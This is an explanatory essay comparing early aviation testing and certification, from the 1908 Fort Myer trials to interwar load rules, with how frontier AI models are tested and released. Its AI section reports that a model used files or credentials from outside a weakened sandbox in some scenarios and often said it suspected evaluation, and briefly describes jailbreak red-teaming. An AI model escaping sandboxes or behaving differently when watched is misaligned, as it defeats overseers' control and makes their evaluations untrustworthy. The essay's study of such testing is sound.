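# Early aviation testing and certification as a precedent for AI standards

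## What certification means for aircraft and what testing means for AI

Several AI developers and policy researchers want governments to test and approve AI systems before release, much as they test and approve aircraft. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies such a rule would bind.

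### An airliner, from application to service

Aircraft certification is a government's check that an aircraft is airworthy, meaning that it meets a written standard for safe flight within stated limits. A type certificate approves a design and covers every aircraft built to it. An airworthiness certificate approves one aircraft for flight, and nobody in the United States may lawfully operate a civil aircraft without one, according to the National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, which describes American practice in 1998.

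The Airbus A321XLR, a long-range airliner derived from the A321neo, went through the European version of the process under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that the agency approves companies as well as aircraft. A design organisation must show that it has the procedures, skills and resources for the work. The agency and the company then agree on the "certification basis", the list of requirements that the design must meet. For a large aeroplane, most of the list comes from a standing code, CS-25. CS-25 did not fully cover one feature of the A321XLR, a new fuel tank in the underbelly of the fuselage. EASA wrote special conditions for the tank on crash safety, fire and occupant protection, so that passengers and crew could still get out safely after an accident.

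Much of any such code concerns strength. The load factor is the load on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. An aeroplane weighing 2,000 kilograms has a load factor of 1 in steady level flight, because its wings carry its weight. In a steady level turn at 60 degrees of bank, they carry 4,000 kilograms, so the load factor is 2. Suppose the worst manoeuvre or gust the designers expect in service gives a load factor of 3. The limit load, which is the greatest load expected in service, is then 6,000 kilograms. If the code sets a factor of safety of 1.5, the wings must bear an ultimate load of 1.5 times the limit load, or 9,000 kilograms, without breaking. (Wings that broke only at 12,000 kilograms would have an actual factor of safety of 2.) Engineers repeat the calculation for each load case, a standard flight or landing condition such as a pull-out from a dive or a landing on one wheel.

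Besides strength, the code covers flying qualities, the stability and control characteristics that make an aircraft easy and safe to fly. The finished certificate also sets operating limits, the speeds, weights and conditions within which it is valid. For systems whose failure would endanger the aircraft, the National Academies give the American goal as no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly that many test hours. The test programme for the A321XLR came to 900 hours on three aircraft, about a millionth of that. Most of the case for such a low failure rate has to come from analysis, tests of parts and the design itself, and flight tests can only catch what those missed.

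Before the main tests begin, the company and the regulator agree on how the company will prove each point and what counts as a pass. *How it Works* (2026), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the American process into seven phases. The applicant drafts certification plans that specify the test, analysis, inspection or simulation for each regulation, and the FAA reviews the plans to establish acceptance criteria. A long demonstration phase follows. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists methods that include simulation, ground tests for fatigue and bird strikes, and flight tests. EASA's experts read documents or watch tests, checking more closely where the risk is higher. In the United States, the applicant's own pilots fly first and submit a report before the official flight tests. The A321XLR required more than 400 joint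 meetings of technical experts and more than 500 certification documents before it was certified. The whole process usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for a Microsoft programme on lessons for AI, Alp gives four purposes of aircraft testing. It helps engineers develop a design, verifies that the design works and is robust, demonstrates to the authority that it complies with the regulations, and checks that the aircraft leaving the factory matches the design and is safe to operate. A single flight can serve more than one of these purposes, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A prototype that flies well may still fail to comply with the regulations, and an aircraft built to a compliant design may have a badly made part.

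That last possibility is why, after the type certificate, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system and issues a production certificate, and each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under delegated certification, authorised private bodies or the manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking on the regulator's behalf. In 1998, company engineers with FAA authority approved most minor design changes. Whoever does the checking, manufacturers and operators have the legal duty to ensure that aircraft conform to the rules, while the FAA polices compliance, according to a 1984 US Supreme Court ruling cited by the National Academies.

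The FAA continues to monitor designs after approving them. Reports of faults and accidents provide service experience, the record of how a design behaves in ordinary use. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, an order that owners inspect, modify or restrict an aircraft already in use. In fiscal year 1997, the FAA's certification service issued 25 type certificates for new aircraft, engines and propellers, and 341 airworthiness directives. Its stated priorities ranked this continuing work above new certificates. The FAA also regulates changes to approved designs through change control, the rules for which alterations need fresh approval. A manufacturer that stretches or re-engines an old model keeps the original test results where they still apply and has to prove the rest of the design.

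### A frontier model, from training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is well within that limit.

The developer first trains the model by adjusting the numbers inside a very large neural network to improve its outputs. Testing starts before training ends. The contents list of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, has headings for evaluations repeated during development, external testing and the release decision. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and testing what it can do requires quite different experiments from testing what it tends to do.

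In one evaluation of Mythos 5.2, participants used the model on difficult biology research tasks, some of them about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from Anthropic's report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the second biological threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have changed it.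 This could hardly happen with an aircraft, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree on the acceptance criteria beforehand.

To test how Claude Mythos 5.2 tends to behave, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and made most of them solvable only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5 on the same test. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

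Testers also try to provoke harmful behaviour directly, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI says that for its GPT-6 Astra model, people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and automated attackers do the same at scale. The company also retries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to see whether any work again, a practice that would be familiar to an aviation engineer.

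Outside organisations also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did METR and Frontier Design. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. All five major American developers take part, but participation is voluntary and CAISI has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

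The developer then writes a safety report, usually called a "system card", and decides whether to release the model. Anthropic, for example, decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. More often the developer releases with conditions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The closest equivalent in aviation is probably an operating limit, although the AI developer sets its own conditions and can change them.

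The law requires very little of this sequence. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). California has a transparency law in force that requires disclosure, and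 similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the developers can run the evaluations themselves, and no agency issues anything like a type certificate.

AI developers' tests serve Alp's four purposes unevenly. They support development, since engineers use bad results during training to decide what to fix, and they partly verify that a model works and resists abuse. They do much less to show compliance, because frontier models have no outside code comparable to CS-25 and companies mostly set their own thresholds. Checking the finished product also works differently for AI. Copies of a model are identical, so nobody needs to check each one for manufacturing defects. But customers use a model together with its safeguards, and outside testers do not always see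 that combination. METR received an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. CAISI often receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, which is a sensible way to learn the worst a model could do but does not show how well the released product resists abuse.

Researchers call the testing or auditing of a developer by an independent body third-party assessment. The broader goal, AI assurance, is evidence and argument, open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Brundage and colleagues think present practice falls well short of that goal. Most outside assessors work from public information. Those with more access get it under individual contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches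 the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released the successor ten weeks later.

### Four meanings of "precedent"

People who call aviation a precedent for AI may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

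People who cite aviation as a precedent for AI may mean that a dangerous technology can become safe. The long fall in aviation accident rates is enough to show that this has happened once. It can't be used to estimate how likely the next technology is to become safe, since people choose aviation as the example because it turned out well.

A more useful claim, though harder to prove, is that regulators, certificates and independent investigators made flying safer. Engines, instruments, radio and pilot training were improving at the same time, so a drop in deaths after a new law may have had little to do with the law. Comparisons between countries help, as do individual cases where an investigator's finding can be traced to a design change, after which that type of failure stopped.

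If the claim is instead about test methods, the relevant evidence is technical and concerns whether structures that passed a test later failed in service, and why. Engineers can answer these questions very well for a metal wing, but their answers rest on the physics of metal, and a laboratory cannot test a language model with a loading rig. It could still adopt the practice of setting the pass mark before the test. It could also test beyond the worst load expected, provided that someone can work out what "load" means for a model.

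Finally, aviation's timeline is hard to draw lessons from. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US government first certified a civil aircraft in March 1927. That interval depended on when Congress chose to act as well as on how fast engineers learned. A legislature in a hurry could copy the statute in a year, but copying the airworthiness code would take longer because much of it came from aircraft that had already failed.

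## Trials, crashes and the first strength tests, 1903 to 1914

When Orville Wright first flew, in December 1903, no government had a standard for aeroplanes, and for about ten years people judged them by watching them fly. Inventors gave public demonstrations, and patrons offered prizes for speed and distance. Armies set acceptance trials, flights that a machine had to complete before the army would pay for it. A successful flight proved that the aeroplane could make that flight on that day, usually with its designer or another expert at the controls. It gave the buyer little idea of how strong the wings were or how long they would last.

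### The US Army's trials at Fort Myer

The US Army Signal Corps advertised for a flying machine on 23 December 1907. *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486* required the machine to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, with fuel for 125 miles. It had to stay in the air for an hour, steer in all directions "under perfect control and equilibrium", and land fit to take off again at once. The Army would pay the full price for a speed of 40 miles per hour and 10% more or less for each mile per hour above or below that, up to 140% at 44. It would reject anything slower than 36. It would measure speed as the average of runs with and against the wind over a course of more than five miles. The bidder had three attempts at each test within 30 days of delivery, at his own expense.

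The Army knew very little about aeroplanes, but it could enforce most of these requirements with a stopwatch and a set of scales. The figures partly reflected what the Wright brothers had told an Army officer, Lieutenant Frank Lahm, they could supply, although they had not yet carried a passenger or flown further than 24 miles. Other clauses had no test, including those asking for a device for a safe descent after an engine failure and a machine simple enough for "an intelligent man" to master in a reasonable time. Whether a machine was under "perfect control" was a matter of opinion, and engineers took decades to learn how to measure such qualities. Bidders had to state what the frame and wings were made of, but not show how much load the wings would bear.

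The Army received 41 bids. It gave contracts to the Wrights, who asked $25,000, and to Augustus Herring, who asked $20,000 and never delivered an aeroplane. Flight Safety Foundation's *Propeller Failure Precipitated Wright Flyer Control Loss* (2003) reproduces much of the Army's log of what followed. Orville Wright first flew at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 3 September 1908, for 71 seconds. By 12 September he had made three solo flights of more than an hour and taken up two officers on shorter ones.

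On 17 September, Wright fitted new propellers to make the machine faster for the upcoming official speed trial. They were probably about nine feet across, four inches more than the old ones. He then took off with Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge as a passenger. After about four minutes, a two-and-a-half-foot piece of the right propeller broke off. A wire bracing the rudder tore out of its fitting, the rudder collapsed, and the machine fell nose first. Wright was seriously injured, and Selfridge died that evening, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane accident.

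Accounts differ on what failed first. The Army's Aeronautical Board blamed the accidental breaking of a propeller blade. Lahm, who led the investigation, thought that vibration had brought the propeller into contact with the wire, and that the blade tapped the wire several times, then broke as it tore the wire loose. This fits the clicking that Wright heard before the break. *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) gives a third account, in which a crack loosened the propeller, which then fouled the wire.

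In either case, the Army's evidence from the hours of successful flying was for an aeroplane with different propellers. The specification had no rules for controlling changes to the machine, so Wright could alter it between tests. He had a financial reason to do so, since each extra mile per hour was worth $2,500 under the price scale.

The War Department postponed the trials for nine months, and the Wrights came back with a rebuilt aeroplane. On 27 July 1909 Orville flew with Lahm for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds. Three days later he flew the speed course with another officer at an average of 42.583 miles per hour, for which the Army paid $30,000, according to This Day in Aviation. The tests were the same as before the crash, so they could still have revealed a weak propeller or badly placed wire only by causing an accident.

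### The British competition at Larkhill

Other armies preferred to compare several machines. A French military contest in 1911 attracted 33 entries, of which 28 appeared and eight reached the final speed test, according to Scientific American's *The French Competition for Military Aeroplanes*. The British War Office held a competition at Larkhill, on Salisbury Plain, in August 1912. It offered a first prize of £4,000 and reserved the right to buy any machine for £1,000.

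The RAF Museum lists the main requirements. An aeroplane had to:

- carry a load of 350 pounds for four and a half hours;
- reach 55 miles per hour;
- take off within 100 yards from long grass, clover or harrowed land;
- climb to 1,000 feet at 200 feet per minute or more;
- land on rough ground, including ploughed land, and stop within 75 yards.

The judges also considered how easily a crew could take the machine apart for transport and put it together again. Thirty-two aeroplanes were entered, 19 of them monoplanes, and 24 took part.

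The winner was a biplane designed, built and flown by Samuel Cody, an American-born showman who had earlier made man-lifting kites for the British army. The RAF Museum considers the design outdated even for 1912. People called it the "flying cathedral" because of its size. *A Summary, to 1914*, a chapter of Vivian and Marsh's *A History of Aeronautics*, reports that it weighed 2,690 pounds, climbed at 280 feet per minute and stopped in 56 yards, easily meeting the requirements for climbing and stopping. It had a 120-horsepower engine. The entrant list in Grace's Guide's *Larkhill Trials* gives 60 horsepower for each of the two Avro biplanes and 100 for the Hanriot monoplanes.

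A powerful engine helps an aeroplane to take off, climb and carry a load, so it earned credit under several headings. The Spectator (1912) reported the following week that the judges had given the prize to the machine with the highest average across all the requirements. Cody won fairly under those rules. The Hanriots arguably had better all-round performance, but the rules did not require the judges to consider which design would be most useful to the army in a year's time.

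The War Office may have had little faith in the ranking. The B.E.2, designed by Geoffrey de Havilland at the government's Royal Aircraft Factory, flew in the trials but could not compete for a prize because the Factory's head, Mervyn O'Gorman, was a judge. The RAF Museum calls it by far the best machine there. The army bought two of Cody's biplanes but went on to order the B.E.2 in large numbers.

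The Larkhill requirements also left out strength. An aeroplane in steady flight has a load factor of 1 no matter how long it flies or how much it carries, and none of the listed tests called for sharp turns or pull-outs from dives, which increase the load. Three weeks of flying also did not show how well a machine would last. Crashes soon followed. A French-built Deperdussin monoplane that had won a £2,000 second prize broke up in the air on 6 September 1912, and a Bristol monoplane from the competition crashed four days later. Cody's first machine, which had been modified, broke up at 500 feet in April 1913 and killed its pilot. An officer who heard the news wrote that it was the fourth machine from the trials to kill a man. The army withdrew the second Cody after it had flown for two and a half hours.

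The competition itself seems to have made the Bristol more dangerous. Its builders had fitted a quick-release catch so that the crew could easily dismantle the aeroplane for the judges, and somebody accidentally triggered the catch in flight.

### The grounding of the monoplanes

The September crashes led the War Office to ground every monoplane in the army. The French government had faced the same problem that spring.

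The thin wings of an early monoplane could not support themselves. Wires running from each wing down to the undercarriage or the bottom of the fuselage stopped the wings from folding upwards under lift. Wires running up to the cabane, a small pylon on top of the fuselage, held the wings up on the ground and against any downward load in the air. A biplane was easier to make strong because struts and wires joined its two wings into a deep frame, like a girder bridge.

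According to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1912*, the French government grounded Blériot monoplanes in March 1912 because of structural failures and lifted the ban after two weeks. Dinger's Aviation Pages' *The misconceptions and myths of the British 1912 "ban" on monoplanes* says instead that the government suspended all monoplane flying in February, and that Louis Blériot, the best-known builder of monoplanes, reported to it in March. His report said that his own earlier designs and those of other companies did not allow for the extra load on the wings when an aeroplane manoeuvred.

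Blériot recommended doubling some of the wires and making the cabane, or pylon, taller. A taller cabane makes the wires meet the wing at a steeper angle, which reduces the tension they must carry and gives the same wire a larger margin of strength. A wire at an angle θ to the wing needs a tension of F ÷ sin θ to supply a vertical pull of F, so a pull of 100 kilograms requires a tension of about 576 kilograms at 10 degrees but only about 292 at 20 degrees. Blériot also advised builders to test every new design by piling sandbags on the wings. The French tested all the monoplanes in their service, modified most of them and scrapped some that could not meet the new guidelines.

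The British took no action on the report. Captain Patrick Hamilton, who died in the army's Deperdussin on 6 September, had strengthened his own Deperdussin at considerable expense and doubled some of its wires. The army's machine had no such changes.

The Royal Aero Club, a private body that licensed British pilots, investigated the crash that killed Capt. Patrick Hamilton. The Public Safety and Accidents Investigation Committee's *Report on the Fatal Accident to Capt. Patrick Hamilton* traces a chain of failures that began in the engine. Investigators found parts of the engine and of the cabane struts about 600 feet from the wreck, so these had come off in the air. Eight of the engine's push rods had broken, something revolving had struck the inside of the engine cover, and a piece of the propeller was missing. The committee could not decide whether a broken valve part had caught the cover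 or a damaged propeller had shaken the engine loose from attachments that were too light for it. Either would have disturbed the cabane, whose front strut stood above the engine. The wires holding the left wing then broke. The committee warned designers to ensure that a failed engine part could not break a vital part of the structure.

After the Bristol crash on 10 September, Colonel Seely, the Secretary for War, stopped the supply of monoplanes and ordered an inquiry. The Navy kept flying its monoplanes. When a member of Parliament asked Seely to hurry the inquiry because Britain was falling behind other countries, he replied that it was dangerous to hurry a committee dealing with life and death, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

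The Departmental Committee on the Accidents to Monoplanes (1913), under the physicist R. T. Glazebrook, conducted the inquiry and concluded that none of the accidents had happened because the aircraft were monoplanes. It found that biplanes were easier to make strong, but that a properly designed monoplane could be as safe. According to a cable in the Evening Post's *Aviation* (1913), the committee also found no evidence that monoplanes were less stable.

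The committee then recommended that the army inspect its existing monoplanes and fly only those that met its requirements or had been altered to meet them. *Progress on Standardised Lines*, another chapter of Vivian and Marsh's history, gives one of the main requirements, that the wings should not collapse if the external bracing wires failed. The Bristol design's bracing had been poor. Its upper wires lay at a flat angle, and its lower wires relied on the undercarriage, so a hard landing could weaken the wings. The committee also asked for government inspectors, regular inspection of aircraft in service, more skilled mechanics in each squadron, and research into wings strong enough to need no external wires.

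Sources disagree about how long the British ban lasted. RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1912* dates it from 12 September 1912, but a question in Hansard for 28 July 1913 refers to an order of 14 September. For the end of the ban, RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1913* gives February 1913, and Dinger's Aviation Pages likewise counts five months. Yet according to Hansard for 13 March 1913, Seely told Parliament that month that the army was still not flying its monoplanes, pending alterations. In July he dated the order that released them to 8 May. His answers are the best evidence, since he was the responsible minister, and they make the ban almost eight months long. The February date probably comes from the committee's report, which the government received on 3 December 1912 and published in February, according to Dinger's Aviation Pages. (Vivian and Marsh date it to March.)

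The order of 8 May released only monoplanes that fully complied with the recommendations, Seely told Parliament (Hansard, 29 July 1913). A later minister said the Blériot had been the only type to comply when the army took it back into use (Hansard). The army never flew its four Flanders monoplanes again and used their engines in B.E.2s.

### Loading wings with sand

Enforcing conditions like these required a way to test a wing's strength on the ground. Testers usually turned the aeroplane upside down, supported it by the fuselage and piled sandbags on the underside of the wings, so that the weight of the sand bent them in the same direction as lift does in flight. Blériot wanted a second test with the aeroplane the right way up, to check the wires that resisted downward loads.

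The Royal Aircraft Factory had already tested its B.E.1 biplane this way in November 1911, four months before Blériot's report. Its staff loaded the wings to three times their normal load, roughly a load factor of 3. The wings held, but the rear spar (one of the two long beams inside each wing) bent more than the front one. Uneven bending twists a wing and changes the angle at which it meets the air, so the designers stiffened the wing. A flight trial would probably not have revealed the problem. After the monoplane inquiry, the Factory's test department tested every type the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air service, was using, including biplanes. At the end of 1913 the War Office set up a permanent inspection department, which had 10,000 staff by the end of the First World War.

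The B.E.1 test stopped at a chosen load, which showed that the wings could bear at least that much. If testers keep adding sand until the wing breaks, they also learn how much more it can bear and which part fails first. This destroys the wing, so it is only worthwhile if the result applies to other aeroplanes of the same design. Breaking tests therefore made more sense once armies began to order aeroplanes in quantity.

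Hoff's *Analysis of Stresses in German Airplanes* (1922) describes German aeroplanes built before 1912 as either just strong enough or far too strong, depending on the designer's intuition or care with calculations. In 1912 a national fund offered valuable prizes for record flights, and the German army placed its first larger orders. The Deutsche Versuchsanstalt für Luftfahrt (DVL), an aviation testing institute, opened the same year at Adlershof, near Berlin. Hoff, who later became its director, dates the founding to the end of the year, while the RAF Museum gives March.

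The DVL's first large task was to run the contest for the Emperor's prize for the best German aircraft engine, held during the winter of 1912–13. It also set up a department for the strength of structures, which relied at first on calculations that the engineer H. Reissner had presented to a scientific society in late 1912. During 1913 the institute worked out basic instructions for aeroplane design in consultation with the people who would have to use them.

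In the autumn manoeuvres of 1913, the German army used its aviation units in larger formations for the first time and found that the aeroplanes were not strong enough to be safe. At the end of the year, testers loaded wings to measure their strength, using methods that the DVL had developed, and they later extended the tests to the fuselage and landing gear. Hoff writes that by 1914 German aeroplanes met all the requirements for strength, but he was not a neutral judge, because he was an officer of the institute that had written many of those requirements. When war broke out, the army decided that it could do without scientific research. The work resumed only in the summer of 1915 and led to the standard wartime load cases.

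### The British tests of 1914

British manufacturers, meanwhile, did not know what they had to build. The army was filling its squadrons with B.E.2s from its own designers, and in 1913 the Aeronautical Society asked the War Office what it was prepared to order from private firms. The War Office replied in February 1914 with a document setting out the tests an aeroplane had to pass and the performance it had to reach. It listed five types: a single-seat "light scout", two kinds of two-seat reconnaissance machine and two kinds of two-seat "fighting aeroplane". The judges at Larkhill had used one list of requirements for every entrant, so a machine with a good average could win without suiting any particular job. A firm could now design for one job and know beforehand what standard its aeroplane had to meet.

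The Society's journal reprinted the document as *Tests for Aeroplanes of Private Design* (1914), introducing it as the first published attempt at official standards for aircraft. A firm had to meet these standards to win an army order, but could ignore them when selling to anyone else. In November, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Aeroplane Design* (1914) reported that Europeans no longer bought aeroplanes by trade name and required them to meet definite specifications. The Institute credited this change with great improvements in safety, stability and range.

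The War Office also required a "minimum factor of safety of 6", which went well beyond anything at Larkhill. The journal objected that this 6 covered only the range between the smallest and greatest stresses the War Office expected in flight. That made it nothing like a factor of 6 in the ordinary engineering sense, which is measured against the greatest load expected in service.

For an aeroplane weighing 600 kilograms, wings that broke at six times its weight, or 3,600 kilograms, would pass. If the most violent manoeuvre in service put 2,400 kilograms on them, a load factor of 4, the true factor of safety would be 3,600 ÷ 2,400, or 1.5. If the manoeuvre produced a load factor of 6, the true factor would be 1, and the wings would be on the point of breaking. Engineers could find the breaking load with sandbags, but to calculate the true factor they also needed to know what loads pilots put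 on the wings in flight, and in 1914 nobody had good measurements of that.

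## Deciding how strong an aeroplane must be, 1915 to 1947

The load on a wing changes whenever the aeroplane changes speed or angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The force changes in size and direction, and it moves along the chord, the straight line from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. Hoff compares the wing to a bridge whose load moves as a truck crosses it. A tester with sandbags can load a wing in only one way at a time, so engineers had to choose a few conditions to represent all the rest and decide how much load to assume in each.

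### Measuring the load in flight

Engineers needed measurements from real flights to decide how large the load should be. In 1912 H. Reissner calculated that curved flight could slightly more than double the load on the wings, and that the worst combination of high speed and large angle of attack could more than triple it. A German scientific society then held a contest for an instrument to record accelerations in flight. Several entries reached the DVL, the testing institute at Adlershof, but war broke out before it could test them.

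The DVL had meanwhile taken another approach and measured the tension in the wires that held the wings up. Its engineers ran a wire over three pulleys so that it bent slightly in the middle. As the tight wire tried to straighten, it pressed on the middle pulley, and a piston transmitted the pressure through a liquid to a gauge. If the tension is S and each half of the wire slopes at an angle γ, the force on the pulley is 2S sin γ. At a slope of 3 degrees, a tension of 500 kilograms produces a force of only about 52 kilograms on the pulley, so a small device could measure a large tension.

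The first flights, in February 1914, were disappointing because the Taube monoplane was too stable for the pilot to manoeuvre hard enough. In June the engineers tried an Albatros biplane. Levelling out of a glide raised the tension in the main wires to 1.69 times its value in level flight, and they calculated from the readings that the total aerodynamic force had doubled. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, credits French engineers with similar flights even earlier. Measurements from one slow biplane were weak evidence for all the aeroplanes in an air force, and when the German authorities repeated the experiments during the war, they could not analyse the results. Hoff nevertheless thought experience had confirmed the conclusions.

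The army soon based a rule on the figure. At the start of the war, designers had to show that wings would bear six times their normal load in a pull-out. Early in 1915 H. Dorner and E. Heller, who were responsible for the strength of aeroplanes, lowered the requirement to 4.5 times. They reasoned that a pull-out doubles the load, and that the doubled load should not take a timber spar past its elastic limit, beyond which the wood does not fully spring back. They put that limit at about 45% of the breaking strength, so the wings had to bear 2 divided by 0.45, or roughly 4.4, times their normal load, which they rounded up.

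### Four load cases for every wing

The German army published its rules for building and delivering aeroplanes, the *Bau- und Liefervorschriften* (BLV), in 1915, 1916 and 1918. Designers could calculate the force on each spar exactly if they had wind-tunnel figures for their wing section, but they often had none. The 1916 edition therefore adopted a simplification by Madelung, an assistant of Hoff's, which set four load cases and specified the position and direction of the aerodynamic force in each.

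The last two columns of the table come from Hoff's worked example of how a total air force of 1,000 kilograms divides between the two spars. A plus sign means an upward load and a minus sign a downward one.

| Case | Flight condition | Where the force acts | Direction | Front spar (kg) | Rear spar (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pulling out of a dive | One-third of the chord behind the front edge | At right angles to the chord | +450 | +550 |
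| B | Glide | Two-thirds of the chord behind the front edge | Upward, 3 to 1 to the chord | −150 | +1,130 |
| C | Vertical dive | Below the wing, by two-thirds of the chord (1916) or one and two-thirds (1918) | Parallel to the chord | −1,450 | +1,450 |
| D | Inverted flight | One-fifth of the chord behind the front edge | Downward, 4 to 1 to the chord | −630 | −280 |

In the example, the front spar lies 6% of the chord behind the front edge and the rear spar lies at 56%, so they are 50% apart. The force in the pull-out acts at 33%, which is 27% behind the front spar. The rear spar therefore takes 27/50 of the load, or about 550 kilograms, and the front spar takes the other 450.

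In the glide, the force acts behind the rear spar. The wing works like a lever, so the rear spar carries more than the whole load and the front spar carries a load in the opposite direction. In the vertical dive, the wing gives no lift, but the air twists it nose downwards, putting a load of 1,450 kilograms on each spar. These two loads are equal and opposite, so a designer who checked only the total would miss them.

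The army multiplied the load in each case by its own load factor. For fighters the factors were 5 in the pull-out, 3.5 in the glide, 2.5 in the dive and 3 in inverted flight. For giant aircraft, which manoeuvred gently, they were only 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 2. With the fighter factors, the rear spar in the example has to bear 2,750 kilograms in the pull-out, 3,625 in the dive and 3,955 in the glide. The pull-out put the greatest total load on the wing, but a rear spar just strong enough for it would have failed in the dive and the glide.

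For the dive case, the 1916 rules represented the twist by placing the air force below the wing by two-thirds of the chord, which Hoff calls aerodynamically incorrect. The 1918 edition increased the distance to one and two-thirds chords, making the twist two and a half times as great, but stopped multiplying it by a load factor. These changes cancelled out for fighters, whose factor had been 2.5, but raised the requirement by two-thirds for giant aircraft, whose factor had been 1.5. Nobody had observed a full dive of the kind the rule assumed, since even fighters never reached its final speed.

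The 1918 edition also sorted aeroplanes into five classes, mainly by weight. The pull-out factors used in calculations ranged from 3.5 for aeroplanes over 5,000 kilograms to 5 for those up to 1,200. According to Ebner, when testers loaded a real wing, it had to hold 10% to 30% more, because its covering and ribs added strength that the calculations left out.

None of the four cases fully described a flight. The wings carried the most load in the pull-out, but the elevator (the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose) was strained most in conditions closer to the glide and dive. Light aeroplanes sometimes came out of dives with damaged elevators.

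### Separating the expected load from the margin

People often called the fighter's factor of 5 its "factor of safety", which Hoff thought misleading. Like the British figure of 6 in 1914, it covered both the extra load of manoeuvres and the margin above that load. The army had deliberately combined the two so that it would not have to agree on each separately. As aeroplanes got faster, the load in a common pull-out rose from two to three times normal, and the true factor of safety fell from 2.5 to about 1.7.

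Baumann (1925), in *Strength Calculations on Airplanes*, pointed out that wings built to break at five times the normal load might bend permanently in ordinary use. If a metal starts to stretch permanently, or yields, at 60% of its breaking strength, a part that breaks at five times the normal load will yield at three times. Baumann calculated that the stress in parts made of duralumin, an aluminium alloy, was 2,500 kilograms per square centimetre at three times the normal load and 2,850 at 3.5 times. One soft grade yielded at 2,650, so parts made of it would stretch permanently between those two loads, though the aeroplane would still pass the official breaking test.

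Baumann also complained that breaking tests show only which parts are too weak. A builder who relies on them strengthens whatever broke and tests again, so the aeroplane gets heavier and the parts that were too strong stay that way. He wanted thorough calculations before any breaking test, and a rule limiting the permanent distortion a stated load could cause.

The rules were already moving in this direction. The Dutch had restricted permanent distortion in 1924. In October 1926 the DVL's provisional rules became, by Ebner's account, the first to separate clearly the load that an aeroplane must expect from the safety factor on top of it, which they set at 2. (A French engineer, P. James, had suggested such a division in 1911.)

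DVL's *Load Assumptions for Calculating the Strength of Airplanes* (1930) divides the margin against permanent stretching by cause. It allows a factor of 1.10 for defects and for errors in calculation, design and construction, 1.10 for corrosion and other changes in use, and 1.15 for loads worse than the designer assumed. The product is about 1.39. A load test on a new part had to reach only 1.10 × 1.15, or about 1.26 times the expected load, presumably because a real part already contains any building errors. The structure also needed a factor of at least 1.8 against breaking.

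This let people argue about each allowance separately, and the institute soon did. An amendment in the same document removed the allowance for corrosion and introduced a smaller total factor, about 1.1, against a much stricter limit on permanent stretching.

Countries used different safety factors. Ebner shows that the German factor against breaking varied between 1.8 and 2.0 from 1926 to 1936. An international commission, CINA, chose 2.0 against breaking and 1.25 against permanent stretching, and Italy and the Netherlands adopted its figures. Britain required 2.0 until 1936 and later lowered it to 1.5, which the American civil rules had required since 1934.

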